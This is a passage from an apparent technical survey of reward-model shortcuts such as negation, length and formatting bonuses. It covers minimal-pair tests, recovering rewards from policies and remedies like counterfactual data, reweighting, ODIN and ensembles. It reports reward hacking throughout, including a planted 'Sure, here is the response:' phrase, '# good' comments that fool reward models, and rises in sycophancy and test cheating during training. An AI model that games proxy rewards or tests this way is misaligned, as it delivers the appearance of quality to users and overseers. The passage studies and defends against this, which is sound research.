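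Both the flip rate and the average margin shift are needed. If a reward model has a margin of 2 on every pair and gives negation a bonus of 0.3, its flip rate is zero and its accuracy is unaffected, but with β = 0.1, reward training would multiply the odds of a negation by exp(3), or about 20. The flip rate matters more for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the ranking. It can also be high when the average margin shift is zero, if the cue raises some scores and lowers others. Bradley-Terry scores have no common scale, so before comparing reward models, one should divide each model's shift by the standard deviation of its scores for several answers to the same prompt.

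Writing these pairs by hand is slow. Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o remove a cue from each example without changing the correct label. A program then checked that the cue was gone, and a second language model checked that the label still held. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept their label. Removing the negation words lowered BERT's probability of contradiction by 7.9 percentage points on average. The words contributed at most this much, because the edits often also removed other cues.

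Their results also show why the data checks are not enough. RoBERTa, trained on the same data as BERT, did not respond to three contradiction cues that BERT relied on. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The cue with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, is a poor example of this. It was an "always" or "every" in the premise with a "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, and it failed the test for both models, but probably only because it is too rare (1% of contradictions) for the drop to be statistically significant. The average drop was 7.4 points, nearly as large as for negation in general.

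### Controls for length, content and fluency

Adding a negation usually changes other things a reward model might score. Length is the simplest to control for. A tester can compare the added negation with an equally long addition that has none, as Zamaraeva and colleagues did for "rather than". Extra words can raise or lower the score, depending on the model. Fein and colleagues compared incorrect answers to arithmetic problems with correct answers of about 170 words and of about 480 words. An older reward model chose the correct answer more often when it was long, while several newer ones chose it less often, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for a preference for length.

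Content is harder to hold fixed because changing a negation word can change the meaning. If no swap like "somebody" for "nobody" leaves the correct label unchanged, the tester can express the same meaning without a negation word. For example, the hedge that Fein and colleagues tested contains "not" but also expresses doubt. If "I could be wrong, but I think the answer is" lowered the score just as much, the doubt, rather than the word "not", would explain the penalty.

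An edit can also make a sentence awkward. One remedy is to compute the probability of both versions with a language model and keep only pairs with similar probabilities. Another is to add an equally awkward phrase without a negation, such as "and true is true", which Naik and colleagues used.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) adapted that test to reward models. They appended five phrases, each randomly either "and true is true" or "and false is not true", to the prompt and to both answers. Accuracy fell by 2 to 7 points for six reward models of the usual scoring type and rose from 71% to 83% for a seventh. These figures provide little evidence about negation, because a fixed bonus for "not" would mostly cancel out when both answers receive the extra text, and the random mixture hides any difference between the two phrases. Adding one phrase at a time to only the rejected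 answer would test for the shortcut.

### What the public benchmarks measure

No public benchmark in common use reports a reward model's accuracy separately for answers with and without negation. Three of them test related weaknesses.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,327 prompts to test whether style can outweigh substance in a reward model's scores. Each prompt has a good and a bad answer, and each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. "Normal" accuracy is measured on pairs in the same style, "easy" accuracy on pairs where the good answer has the more elaborate style, and "hard" accuracy on pairs where the bad answer does. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly changed to "entanglement", and 4.66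 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

The best model in the original study did worse than guessing on the hard comparisons. Scores have risen a great deal since, as the figures in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) show:

| Reward model | Average | Easy | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the original study (Skywork, Llama 8B) | 70.1% | 89.0% | 46.6% | 42.4 points |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 74.4% | 90.3% | 54.8% | 35.5 points |
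| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 82.6% | 91.9% | 70.1% | 21.8 points |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 92.8% | 97.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 points |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B with extra training data | 96.0% | 97.6% | 93.5% | 4.1 points |

A newer judge built on the language model Qwen3.5-27B averaged 91.5%, according to *Skill-RM* (2026).

The gap between easy and hard accuracy is more informative than the average. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), an attempt to remove a reward model's biases raised its hard accuracy from 42.4% to 52.6% and lowered its easy accuracy from 87.6% to 82.0%. Those opposite changes are what one would expect if the model had stopped relying on style, but the average rose by only 1.7 points.

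A reward model can score well on RM-Bench and still give a bonus for a particular phrase. Of the four Skywork-Reward-V2 models that Zamaraeva and colleagues tested, those with higher RM-Bench scores gave "rather than" larger bonuses. The better models may spread their rewards over a wider range, which would enlarge every difference, but they clearly still favored this phrase despite their resistance to length and Markdown.

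reWordBench covers more kinds of edit. Wu and colleagues applied 28 transformations, from typos to paraphrases, that should leave the ranking of two answers unchanged. The test closest to a word-level shortcut added the comment "# bad" to every line of correct computer code and "# good" to every line of incorrect code. Comments have no effect on what a program does, but eight of ten leading reward models then preferred the incorrect code more often than not. One fell from 93% accuracy to 22%. Some other edits barely affected accuracy but changed the raw scores drastically, which is why margin shift is worth reporting too. The models date from December 2024, and later ones may do better.

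The third benchmark, Contrast Instructions, tests whether a reward model uses the prompt. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, matched similar prompts that need different answers, such as what "RAM" and "ROM" stand for. Reward models based on LLaMA-7B, an early open model, picked the right answer for a prompt 53.6% of the time and the right prompt for an answer 49.4% of the time. People scored 82.8% and 81.7%. These scores are weak evidence about reward models in 2026, but the design is well suited to testing negation. "Which of these animals are mammals?" and "Which of these animals are not mammals?" differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a reward model that ignored the prompt could do no better than chance on them.

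### Looking for cues nobody has thought of

These tests all require someone to suspect negation first. Searching for the words a reward model scores highest can reveal unexpected cues. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000 per model, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model's highest-scoring tokens included "LOVE", "felicity" and "HOPE". The rankings differed markedly even between models from the same developer, so finding no shortcut in one reward model is little evidence that another lacks it. The models also tended to overrate common tokens, so a high score for "not" should be compared with the scores of equally common words.

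One-word answers are poorly suited to testing for negation, because a negation word needs something to negate. Christian and colleagues extended the search to longer sequences, but there are soon too many to try them all. For the guitar classifier, a tester could instead fill the blank in "___ is singing" with every possible word and look for high-scoring sentences that aren't contradictions.

Language models can also propose the cues. Ravuru and Srivastava showed a language model unlabelled examples and asked it for surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for a text. The model proposed 625 patterns on MultiNLI, and 172 remained after they removed duplicates and faulty code. Testing each pattern against three labels required 516 tests, of which about 26 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. They therefore corrected for the number of tests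 and required each result to hold on separate data. The final ten patterns included negation in the hypothesis, though nobody had told the model to look for it.

This method can find patterns that word counts miss. On a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, the ten words most associated with toxicity were all insults, but the proposed patterns also included mentions of religion, race and sexual orientation, which the classifiers wrongly treated as signs of toxicity. However, code cannot easily detect tone or style, so the method would miss an overconfident manner even if it caught the word "never".

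*RewardExplainer* (2026) has a language model explain a reward model's scores, then uses edited answers to filter the explanations. From 50 pairs of answers, it produced six possible routes to reward hacking, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Fifty pairs are too few to catch a rare cue. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) instead uses the reward model's own scores to guide the search for texts it misjudges, because each reward model makes different mistakes.

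Developers with access to the reward model's internal activity can also look for the shortcut there. Fein and colleagues averaged the final hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its score, separately over answers with a feature and answers without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. If the score is w · h plus a constant, where h is the hidden state, the part of the score that comes from this direction is (w · p)(p · h). For negation, one could compute p from pairs like "Nobody is singing" and "Somebody is singing". A large w · p would mean the score responds strongly to whatever differs between the two kinds of sentence.

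The method worked for length, hedging and answer position, but a single direction did not capture sycophancy (agreeing with the user) or a preference for a particular language model's style. A small w · p is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has no bias. The method also needs examples of the feature, so it can only confirm biases that someone already suspects.

### While the policy trains

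During reward training, the developer can count the cue in the policy's outputs and in the reference policy's outputs for the same prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% of outputs, the developer needs about 430 outputs from each policy. Detecting the rise this early is useful because a cue that starts out rare spends much of its growth at low frequencies. Rarer words need far larger samples. If "goblin" went from one answer in 78,000 to one in 7,800, detecting the change would take roughly 80,000 answers from each policy. Counting words takes very little compute, so the developer can rank the whole vocabulary by how much each word's frequency has changed. OpenAI, by contrast, checked "goblin" only because a researcher happened to notice it.

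A rising count doesn't reveal the cause, so the next step is to compare the rewards of outputs with and without the cue for the same prompt, as OpenAI did. This comparison can mislead, as *Alignment Tampering* (2026) shows with a policy whose answers mentioning "AI" were also better in other ways. Because of that difference in quality, four reward models gave the policy's answers with the keyword higher average scores, even though all four gave answers with the keyword lower average scores in a direct test. To find out whether "not" itself raises the reward, the developer can edit the negation out of the policy's own outputs, with the same controls as before, and score both versions.

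People also need to judge the outputs, because the proxy reward rises whether or not the text improves. Raters should judge samples from several points in training without seeing the reward. In the guitar example with β = 0.1, true success falls from 54% to 39%, and raters would probably detect the drop by judging about 170 outputs each from the start and end of training. With β = 0.2, it falls only to 49%, and detecting that takes about 1,560 outputs from each.

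Raters need to judge far fewer outputs if those with and without the cue are scored separately. In the same example, 30% of the negated outputs are real contradictions, compared with 55% of the others, and about 60 outputs of each kind are enough to detect the difference. If the negated outputs are worse and becoming more common, quality is probably falling even if the overall average hasn't visibly changed. This method relies on raters who don't share the reward model's bias toward the cue. Raters who like "not X, but Y" when they see it once should judge longer texts or several answers together, so that they notice the repetition.

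### After training: inferring the reward from the policy

An outside auditor may have a trained chatbot and its earlier version but no access to the reward model. The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty can be turned around to estimate the reward:

r(y) = β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + constant

In the guitar example with β = 0.1, the share of negated outputs rises from 5% to 64%, an increase of 3.5 in log-odds. Multiplying this increase by β gives 0.35, the reward gap that caused the rise.

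In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to whole answers. They train a scorer to distinguish the trained policy's answer from four answers by the earlier policy. As the scorer improves, its scores approach the log ratio in the formula, up to a constant for each prompt. In experiments with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the recovered and actual rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89.

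One method makes the recovered reward readable with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the scorer's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many. Each feature adds to or subtracts from the score. The method flags a feature if it adds to the reward on known examples of hacking and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. For a policy that refused too often, it flagged 19 features: seven for refusal templates, seven for deference and hedging, and five for phrases that invoke safety.

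In three settings, a hacking score based on the flagged features was higher for a randomly chosen hacked output than for a randomly chosen normal one 86% to 91% of the time. The figure was 68% to 72% for the proxy reward and 58% to 79% for simple rules such as measuring length.

The method works only after training is complete, and it needs about 100 to 500 known examples of hacking, so it may miss a kind that nobody has recognised. Its formula also attributes to the reward anything that became more common during training. In the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues, the recovered reward would favour following hints, although the actual reward was given only for correct answers. If the original reward model is still available, scoring minimal pairs with it can distinguish behaviour it favours from behaviour that only became more common.

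## Which changes to the reward model remove the shortcut?

Once minimal pairs have shown that a reward model gives points for the word "not" itself, its developer can change the training data, the weight of each example, how the model scores text, or the number of reward models. Researchers have tested some of these remedies on negation and others by training a policy, but apparently nobody has tested the same remedy both ways.

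### Adding the missing examples

The most direct remedy is to add negated sentences that are not contradictions. By the four-word list, MultiNLI has 3,513 of these and 11,158 negated contradictions. For the negation words to stop predicting the label, contradictions would have to be equally common among hypotheses with and without them. That would require about 26,000 negated hypotheses labeled entailment or neutral, which is 22,500 more than the dataset has. Adding them would enlarge it by 11%.

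A developer could also reach the same balance by adding contradictions without a negation word. This would take about 368,000 new examples, because hypotheses without negation vastly outnumber those with it. Fewer examples would still help teach a classifier about antonyms and swapped roles, but would barely weaken the negation cue.

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used a language model to produce the missing examples for SNLI. To choose where to start, Román Jaimes ranked every two-word sequence w by how strongly it predicts a label l:

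score(w, l) = log count(w, l) × log [P(l | w) / P(l)]

"Nobody is" ranked highest for contradiction, occurring in 1,784 contradictions and never with another label. GPT-5 mini then took 14,631 examples containing high-ranking sequences and rewrote each premise to change the correct label, leaving the hypothesis as it was. For instance, it made "The boys are outside" false by changing the premise so that the two boys were jumping on a trampoline indoors. Each of these hypotheses now appears with two different labels, so nothing in the hypothesis alone can predict the label, including cues that no one has listed.

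Before fine-tuning, ELECTRA-Small, a compact language model, classified both versions of an example correctly 63.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on the paired examples raised that to 81.0% but lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples from 89.4% to 84.1%. Román Jaimes then mixed in an equal number of ordinary examples, drawing new ones for each pass through the data. The gain on paired examples was the same, and accuracy on ordinary examples fell only to 88.4%.

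The same procedure produced the training and test pairs, so some of the gain may come from adapting to GPT-5 mini's edits. The new data also contain no neutral "nobody is" sentences, which matters for the guitar example. The procedure turns contradictions into entailments, and every "nobody is" sentence began as a contradiction. A classifier could therefore still learn that "nobody" rules out "neutral". "Nobody is singing" is a neutral example with negation, the group on which standard MultiNLI models usually do worst, according to Jones and colleagues.

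*AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) generates examples without ranking any cues. It finds the words that most affect a classifier's prediction, blanks them out and has a language model fill the gaps so that the example fits a different label. Adding one new version of each of 20,000 SNLI training examples raised BERT's average accuracy on six harder or unfamiliar test sets from 60.4% to 68.4%. The larger RoBERTa model gained less, going from 75.1% to 78.3%. In one case, BERT had labelled "A woman not paying attention to the camera" a contradiction of a premise about a cook smiling away from the camera, but it correctly chose entailment after the extra training.

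AutoCAD keeps a new example only if the original classifier agrees with its label. This could preserve the shortcut, because a classifier that predicts contradiction whenever "nobody" appears would reject a correctly labelled neutral sentence containing the word. Independent judges, such as the two language models that checked Román Jaimes's examples, are safer if they don't make the same error.

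### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Preference data have no premise to rewrite, but a developer can pair answers with different prompts. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took each prompt and borrowed the chosen and rejected answers from two other randomly selected prompts. They counted any answer written for the prompt as better than a borrowed one, and any two borrowed answers as tied, so each original pair yields eight new pairs with a winner and six ties. To save computing time, they added only pairs that an ordinary reward model had misjudged by a clear margin, which increased the data from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

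Across all the new pairs, winners and losers contain the same mix of originally chosen and rejected answers, so "not" is equally common in both. The ties also penalise any fixed bonus, because a reward model that always gives points for "not" will score two irrelevant answers differently if only one contains it.

The reward model could still rank every added pair correctly and keep the shortcut if it gave the bonus only to answers that fit the prompt. None of the new pairs compares two fitting answers, and a trained policy writes mostly fitting answers. The experimental results are nevertheless encouraging. Liu, Xiong and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen answers in the training data. They then inserted the phrase at random into a policy's answers and used an ordinary reward model and one trained with borrowed answers to pick the best of 8 or 64. The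 model trained with borrowed answers picked answers with the phrase less often.

Policies improved too. With best-of-64 sampling, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%, while the average answer shrank from 2,992 to 1,770 characters. For a policy trained with DPO, the win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. The reward model's average accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, although its accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

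### Giving the exceptions more weight

Instead of collecting more exceptions, a developer can make the existing ones count for more. Sagawa and colleagues divide the examples into groups by label and cue, and train on

loss = the largest of the groups' average losses

In ordinary training, a group's influence depends on its size, so MultiNLI's entailments without negation count 44 times as much as its 1,521 entailments with negation. The worst-group loss stays high if the classifier does poorly on the smaller group, however well it does on the larger one.

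Giving the exceptions extra weight has almost no effect if the classifier memorises them, as BERT did, because their loss is then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combine the weighting with strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit individual examples.

The groups don't have to match the shortcut exactly. In a test on photographs of faces, a classifier trained to recognise blond hair could use the person's sex as a shortcut. The researchers withheld sex, supplied a related attribute (whether the person wore lipstick) and formed 64 groups from five attributes and the label. Accuracy on the worst of the true groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they supplied sex and 37.8% with ordinary training. An incomplete list of negation words might therefore still help with the words it misses.

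*Just Train Twice* (2021) needs no group labels for its training examples. It trains a classifier, finds the examples the classifier gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on those. Negation in MultiNLI remains a standard test for such methods, as in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025). For preference data, the equivalent groups would be pairs in which only the chosen answer contains the cue and pairs in which only the rejected answer does.

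### Weights that change during training

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, set the weights of preference pairs by testing the reward model while it learns. A program edits the chosen answer to remove a surface feature such as headings, repetition or flattering phrases. If m is the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one and m_edit is its lead after an edit, the pair's sensitivity score is

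s = average of |m − m_edit| + μ × share of edits with m_edit < 0

This combines the margin shift and the flip rate, with μ setting how much a flip counts. The pair's weight and the training loss are

w = max(w_min, 1 − γs)

loss = average of w × [−log σ(m)]

The researchers used γ = 1 and w_min = 0.1. If removing the headings cuts a pair's lead from 0.8 to 0.3, its weight falls to 0.5. No pair drops out entirely. A pair that the program cannot edit safely keeps its full weight.

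With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, while accuracy on the easy ones barely changed (91.3% to 91.1%). With the 8-billion-parameter version, accuracy on the hard comparisons rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Training required about 12% more resources.

The timing of the scores made a large difference for the smaller model:

| When the program computed the scores | Hard accuracy | Overall accuracy |
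|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Before training | 38.5% | 66.4% |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 40.2% | 67.7% |
| Throughout training | 50.0% | 73.1% |

Weighting pairs by scores computed before the reward model was trained did harm. An untrained reward model has not yet learned any shortcuts, so how much the edits change its output poorly predicts which pairs will later cause it to learn one. The resulting weights are wrong and suppress useful pairs.

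DynaCF's edits do not cover negation, but it is possible to estimate what an added rule for corrective phrases would do. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3, in which "X, not Y" multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.35. An ordinary reward model could learn this as a bonus of log 1.35, or 0.30. Suppose that the answers are otherwise equal and the bonus is b. If the chosen answer has the phrase, removing it reduces the lead by b, so the pair's weight is 1 − b. If only the rejected answer has it, there is nothing to remove and the weight stays at 1. Setting the gradient of the weighted loss to zero gives

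1.35 × (1 − b) = exp(b)

so b is about 0.14. The method would halve the bonus without removing it, because the weights return to normal as the model stops relying on the phrase. Even so, half a bonus is much less dangerous than a whole one. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the phrase by about 4, compared with 20 under ordinary training.

### Putting the shortcut in a separate part of the model

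A reward model can also learn the shortcut in a component that the developer later throws away. *ODIN* (2024) does this for length. Its reward model has two outputs, Q for quality and L for length, and learns to predict raters' choices from their sum. Two extra terms keep them apart:

loss = −log σ(Q_chosen + L_chosen − Q_rejected − L_rejected) + λ₁ (|ρ(Q, length)| − ρ(L, length)) + λ₂ |w_Q · w_L|

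Here ρ is a correlation across a batch of answers, and w_Q and w_L are the weights that compute Q and L. The λ₁ term rewards L for correlating with length and penalises Q for doing so, and the λ₂ term pushes w_Q and w_L to be perpendicular. Reinforcement learning then uses only Q.

The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the reward model still clearly favored longer answers. It ranked 82.4% of pairs correctly when the chosen answer was longer, but only 45.4% when the rejected answer was longer. Since raters chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs, these figures imply that Q still scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for an ordinary reward model.

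A probable reason is that ODIN computes the correlation across answers to different prompts, whereas both raters and reinforcement learning compare answers to the same prompt. Some of the remaining preference for length may also be justified, because a longer answer can be more complete. A version of ODIN for negation would need to compute its penalty by comparing answers to the same prompt.

Even so, GPT-4 and eight college students both rated ODIN's policies higher than ordinary ones at the same length. ODIN's policies also did better than policies trained with a simple penalty on length.

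More recent designs try to separate quality from shortcuts without anyone naming the shortcut. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the model's internal representation into a "causal" part c and a "non-causal" part n. The reward depends only on c. An adversary, a small extra network, tries to predict the rater's choice from n, and the rest of the model learns to make it fail:

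loss = L_pref + λ₁ KL_c + λ₂ L_rec + λ₃ KL_n − λ₄ L_adv

L_pref is the usual preference loss. The KL terms penalize information stored in each part, L_rec requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation, and L_adv is the adversary's loss.

It is not clear why this would remove a shortcut. By definition, a shortcut predicts raters' choices in the training data, and the adversary penalises n for containing anything that predicts them. That pushes "not" towards c, which determines the reward. Only the penalty on c works against this, and it should remove weak predictors before strong ones. The ODIN paper cites a related result, that separating such factors is impossible without labels or further assumptions.

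The method nevertheless did well on a harsh test. Yang and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, that answer was the chosen one 94% of the time, so the phrase was a far stronger cue than negation is in SNLI. On test pairs in which the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected answers, the standard reward model was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than one trained on clean data, while the factored model lost only 1.7 points.

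Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, compute the reward as θ · Φ. The list θ records how strongly each of many features is present in an answer, and Φ holds one weight per feature, shared by all answers. Neither can be negative, and training maximises

E[log-likelihood of the raters' choices] − η KL(θ) − η KL(Φ)

where each KL term measures the distance from a prior that favours values near zero. A feature that contributes little should therefore end up with almost no weight. The model handles a rare or weak cue well for this reason, but a strong shortcut improves the likelihood and can earn its place.

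On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12. A sound reward model would probably show a negative correlation there, since the wrong answers are more elaborate. The researchers also trained two policies, and average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 67.5% to 75.0% for one and from 62.1% to 62.3% for the other. These averages are recomputed from the individual scores, because the paper's table lists lower starting averages that do not match its columns. Two-thirds of the larger gain came from a single trivia test, so these scores are weak evidence about shortcuts.

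If the reward model is already finished, a developer can edit its last layer. *HARVE* (2026) compares good answers with matched answers that exploit the reward model, and finds several directions in the model's internal activity that separate them. It then removes those directions from the vector w that computes the score. With perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each of length 1, the new vector is

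w′ = w − (w · u₁)u₁ − (w · u₂)u₂ − …

HARVE requires a small set of examples and no further training. In tests on eight reward models, it improved robustness and preserved general ability.

### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses the average or the lowest score. It works well against errors that differ between models. Suppose that model k gives an answer its true reward plus a shared bonus b for negation and its own random error e_k. The average over K models is

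true reward + b + (e₁ + … + e_K) / K

Averaging the scores of K reward models tends to cancel their random errors as K grows, but the bonus they all give the surface cue stays the same size. Taking the lowest score doesn't remove the bonus either, because every model's score includes it. The models also won't disagree in a way that warns the developer.

Ensemble members trained on the same data will usually share the negation bonus, because more than half of SNLI's negated pairs are contradictions regardless of random seed. Bonuses for rare cues may vary between members. When Pang and colleagues retrained their translation classifier and generator, the overused word changed from run to run, so an ensemble might have diluted each of those bonuses. Using different base models could also help, since RoBERTa ignored some cues that BERT had learned from the same data.

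Duan and colleagues used an ensemble as a baseline. With 40,000 training pairs, it raised a small Gemma model's average accuracy on a reward-model benchmark from 64.5% to 65.2%. With 400,000 pairs, it lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 67.0%. Several studies of trained policies, summarised in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), found that ensembles slow reward hacking but do not prevent it.

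Weight averaging is a variant of the ensemble that takes less compute to run, because it combines several fine-tuned models into one by averaging their parameters. The ODIN paper cites work in which weight averaging made reward models more robust to unfamiliar text. Like an ensemble, it preserves any shortcut the models have in common.

### Training on the reward model's own mistakes

Adversarial training searches for texts that the current reward model overrates, adds them to the training data with correct labels, and retrains the model. For the guitar classifier, a generator might find "Nobody is singing", which a reliable judge would label neutral. The new examples cover the kinds of text that the policy would otherwise produce, which may be rare in an ordinary dataset.

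*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* reports that adversarially trained reward models were harder to hack and produced better policies. Nobody has to suspect negation beforehand, but the judge must be able to recognise the error. A judge that favours "not X, but Y" would approve the overrated answers and leave the reward model's bonus for that phrasing in place. The search also has to be broad, because each round corrects only the mistakes it finds.

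### Which remedies have faced a policy

A reward model that does better on a benchmark may still fail when a policy trains against it. Yang and colleagues found an example in InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the reward model's representation to filter out irrelevant information. On mathematics problems, InfoRM picked the better solution 66.1% of the time, close to the standard reward model's 67.9%. But a policy trained with InfoRM solved only 48.0% of the problems, compared with 67.8% for a policy trained with the standard model and 66.9% for the policy before reward training. A policy trained with the factored model solved 74.0%.

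| Remedy | Does someone have to name the shortcut? | Policy test | Cues tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten premises (Román Jaimes) | No, word counts find it | None | "nobody is" and other two-word cues |
| Generated examples (Wen and colleagues) | No | None | No single cue |
| Borrowed answers (Liu, Xiong and colleagues) | No | DPO, best-of-n | Length, planted phrase |
| Worst-group loss (Sagawa and colleagues) | Yes, to form the groups | None | Negation |
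| Changing weights (Liu, Miao and colleagues) | Yes, to write the edits | None | Length, format, verbosity, tone |
| Separate length output (*ODIN*) | Yes | Reinforcement learning | Length |
| Factored representation (Yang and colleagues) | No | Reinforcement learning | Length, planted phrase |
| Non-negative features (Duan and colleagues) | No | Reinforcement learning, best-of-n | Length, format |
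| Adversarial training | No | Reinforcement learning | Whatever the search finds |

The remedies tested on negation were tested only on classifiers. The experiments on policies dealt with length or a planted phrase, which developers can ignore without losing any meaning. Negation is harder because "not" changes what a sentence means, so a remedy's success with length is only moderate evidence that it would work for negation.

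### Will the policy switch to another cue?

The most serious worry about removing one shortcut is that the policy will find another, as Pang and colleagues suspected their translation generator would. For negation, the substitutes include synonyms such as "no one" and verbs that imply a denial. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* counts such verbs among the misleading cues in FEVER.

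Fixing one shortcut can also create another. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people who rewrite examples by hand tend to make the same few edits, which can strengthen old cues or introduce new ones. HARVE's analysis suggests that exploitable features occupy several directions in a reward model's representation, so removing one direction would leave the others.

But a leftover cue is often rarer in the reference policy's outputs, so using it as frequently usually incurs a larger KL penalty. In the guitar example with β = 0.1, training raised "nobody" and similar words from 5% of outputs to 64%. If the developer removed the bonus for those words but missed a synonym that the reference policy writes 1% of the time, the same bonus would raise the synonym to 25%. That is an improvement, but it shrinks if the developer uses a weaker KL penalty.

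Remedies that cover many cues at once are less vulnerable to a policy switching to another shortcut. Rewriting the premise neutralises every cue in the hypothesis, and borrowed answers work against any feature that earns points regardless of the prompt. Students also preferred the answers of ODIN's policies to others of similar length, which suggests that those policies had not switched entirely to other shortcuts. Word lists, group definitions and editing rules are more vulnerable, so a developer who uses them should search again for unknown cues after each fix.

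### Keeping correct denials

The crudest remedy is to subtract points for every negation word. Suppose the guitar classifier gives 0.9 to both "Nobody is on the stage" and "Nobody is singing", and 0.1 to "Somebody is singing". A penalty of 0.8 correctly lowers "Nobody is singing" to 0.1, but it also lowers "Nobody is on the stage" to 0.1, although that sentence is a real contradiction. No fixed penalty can separate the two, because they contain the same negation word.

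In chatbots, a blanket penalty would discourage nearly as many useful corrections as unneeded ones, judging by Peng and colleagues' labels. Developers have overcorrected before, and some newer reward models penalise long correct answers as a result.

Some of the subtler remedies carry the same risk. A version of ODIN that forced the correlation between reward and negation to zero would undervalue negation wherever negated answers really are better. HARVE's edit could do the same if one of its directions represented negation in general. That kind of erasure harmed Joshi and colleagues' classifiers.

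Worst-group training avoids this because it requires accuracy on negated contradictions as well as on other negated sentences. A careful version of DynaCF could avoid it too. If an answer needs its negation, no edit can remove the negation word and preserve the meaning, so the pair would keep its full weight.

To teach a chatbot's reward model when a correction is useful, developers could build preference pairs from Peng and colleagues' categories. The chosen answer would include the correction when the context calls for it and omit it otherwise, while the rejected answer would do the opposite. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the phrase alone wouldn't predict which answer was chosen, so the reward model would have to use the context. The labels would be noisy because people find these distinctions hard, but random disagreement would mostly weaken the training signal without adding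 a new reward for the phrase.

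## Which changes to policy training limit the damage?

A developer who cannot remove the shortcut from the reward model can still change how the policy trains against that model. The usual safeguard, the KL penalty, is already part of the training objective.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot stop

The penalty limits how much any behaviour can change in frequency. If the policy's divergence from the reference policy is K, the probability of any event can change by at most √(K/2). To guarantee that the guitar policy's true success rate falls by at most five percentage points, K must stay below 0.005. Training with β = 0.1 raises K to 1.27, which gives a limit of 80 points. The success rate starts at 54%, so this limit does not rule out a fall to zero.

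Common words add little to the divergence from the reference policy. The reference policy writes a negation in 5% of its outputs, so a policy that always writes one has a divergence of log 20, or 3.0. A policy that always writes the same string of ten words, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the reference policy, has a divergence of 92. With β = 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.3 from the reward for the negation habit and 9.2 from the reward for the gibberish. The penalty is therefore much better at preventing gibberish than at preventing a fluent habit.

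Some training runs also allow far more divergence than a policy needs to always write a negation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used β = 0.0001, and its policies reached divergences of about 200. At that β, the penalty for always writing a negation would be 0.0003 units of reward.

The evidence is mixed on whether a larger β improves the policy or only slows its training. Pang and colleagues cite a finding by Gao and colleagues that a larger β did not raise the gold score reached at a given divergence, and only changed how fast the policy got there. But *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the policy won more comparisons with its starting version when β was 0.1 than when it was 0.01. Both results can be right, because if a run of fixed length would otherwise go past the peak in true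 reward, slowing it down leaves the policy closer to the peak.

The KL penalty also holds back real improvement. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* compares reward training with and without the penalty on Llama 3.1 8B. The penalty removed 41% of the rise in sycophancy and 26% of the gain in helpfulness. On programming tasks, it removed 25% of the rise in cheating on tests but 42% of the gain in problems solved.

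Choosing β takes a second source of judgement, as Pang and colleagues point out, because the proxy reward always favours a smaller β.

### Bounding the reward

Bradley-Terry scores have no upper limit, so a policy can keep gaining by adding more of whatever the reward model favours. Fu and colleagues propose a method called Preference As Reward, which replaces the score r with

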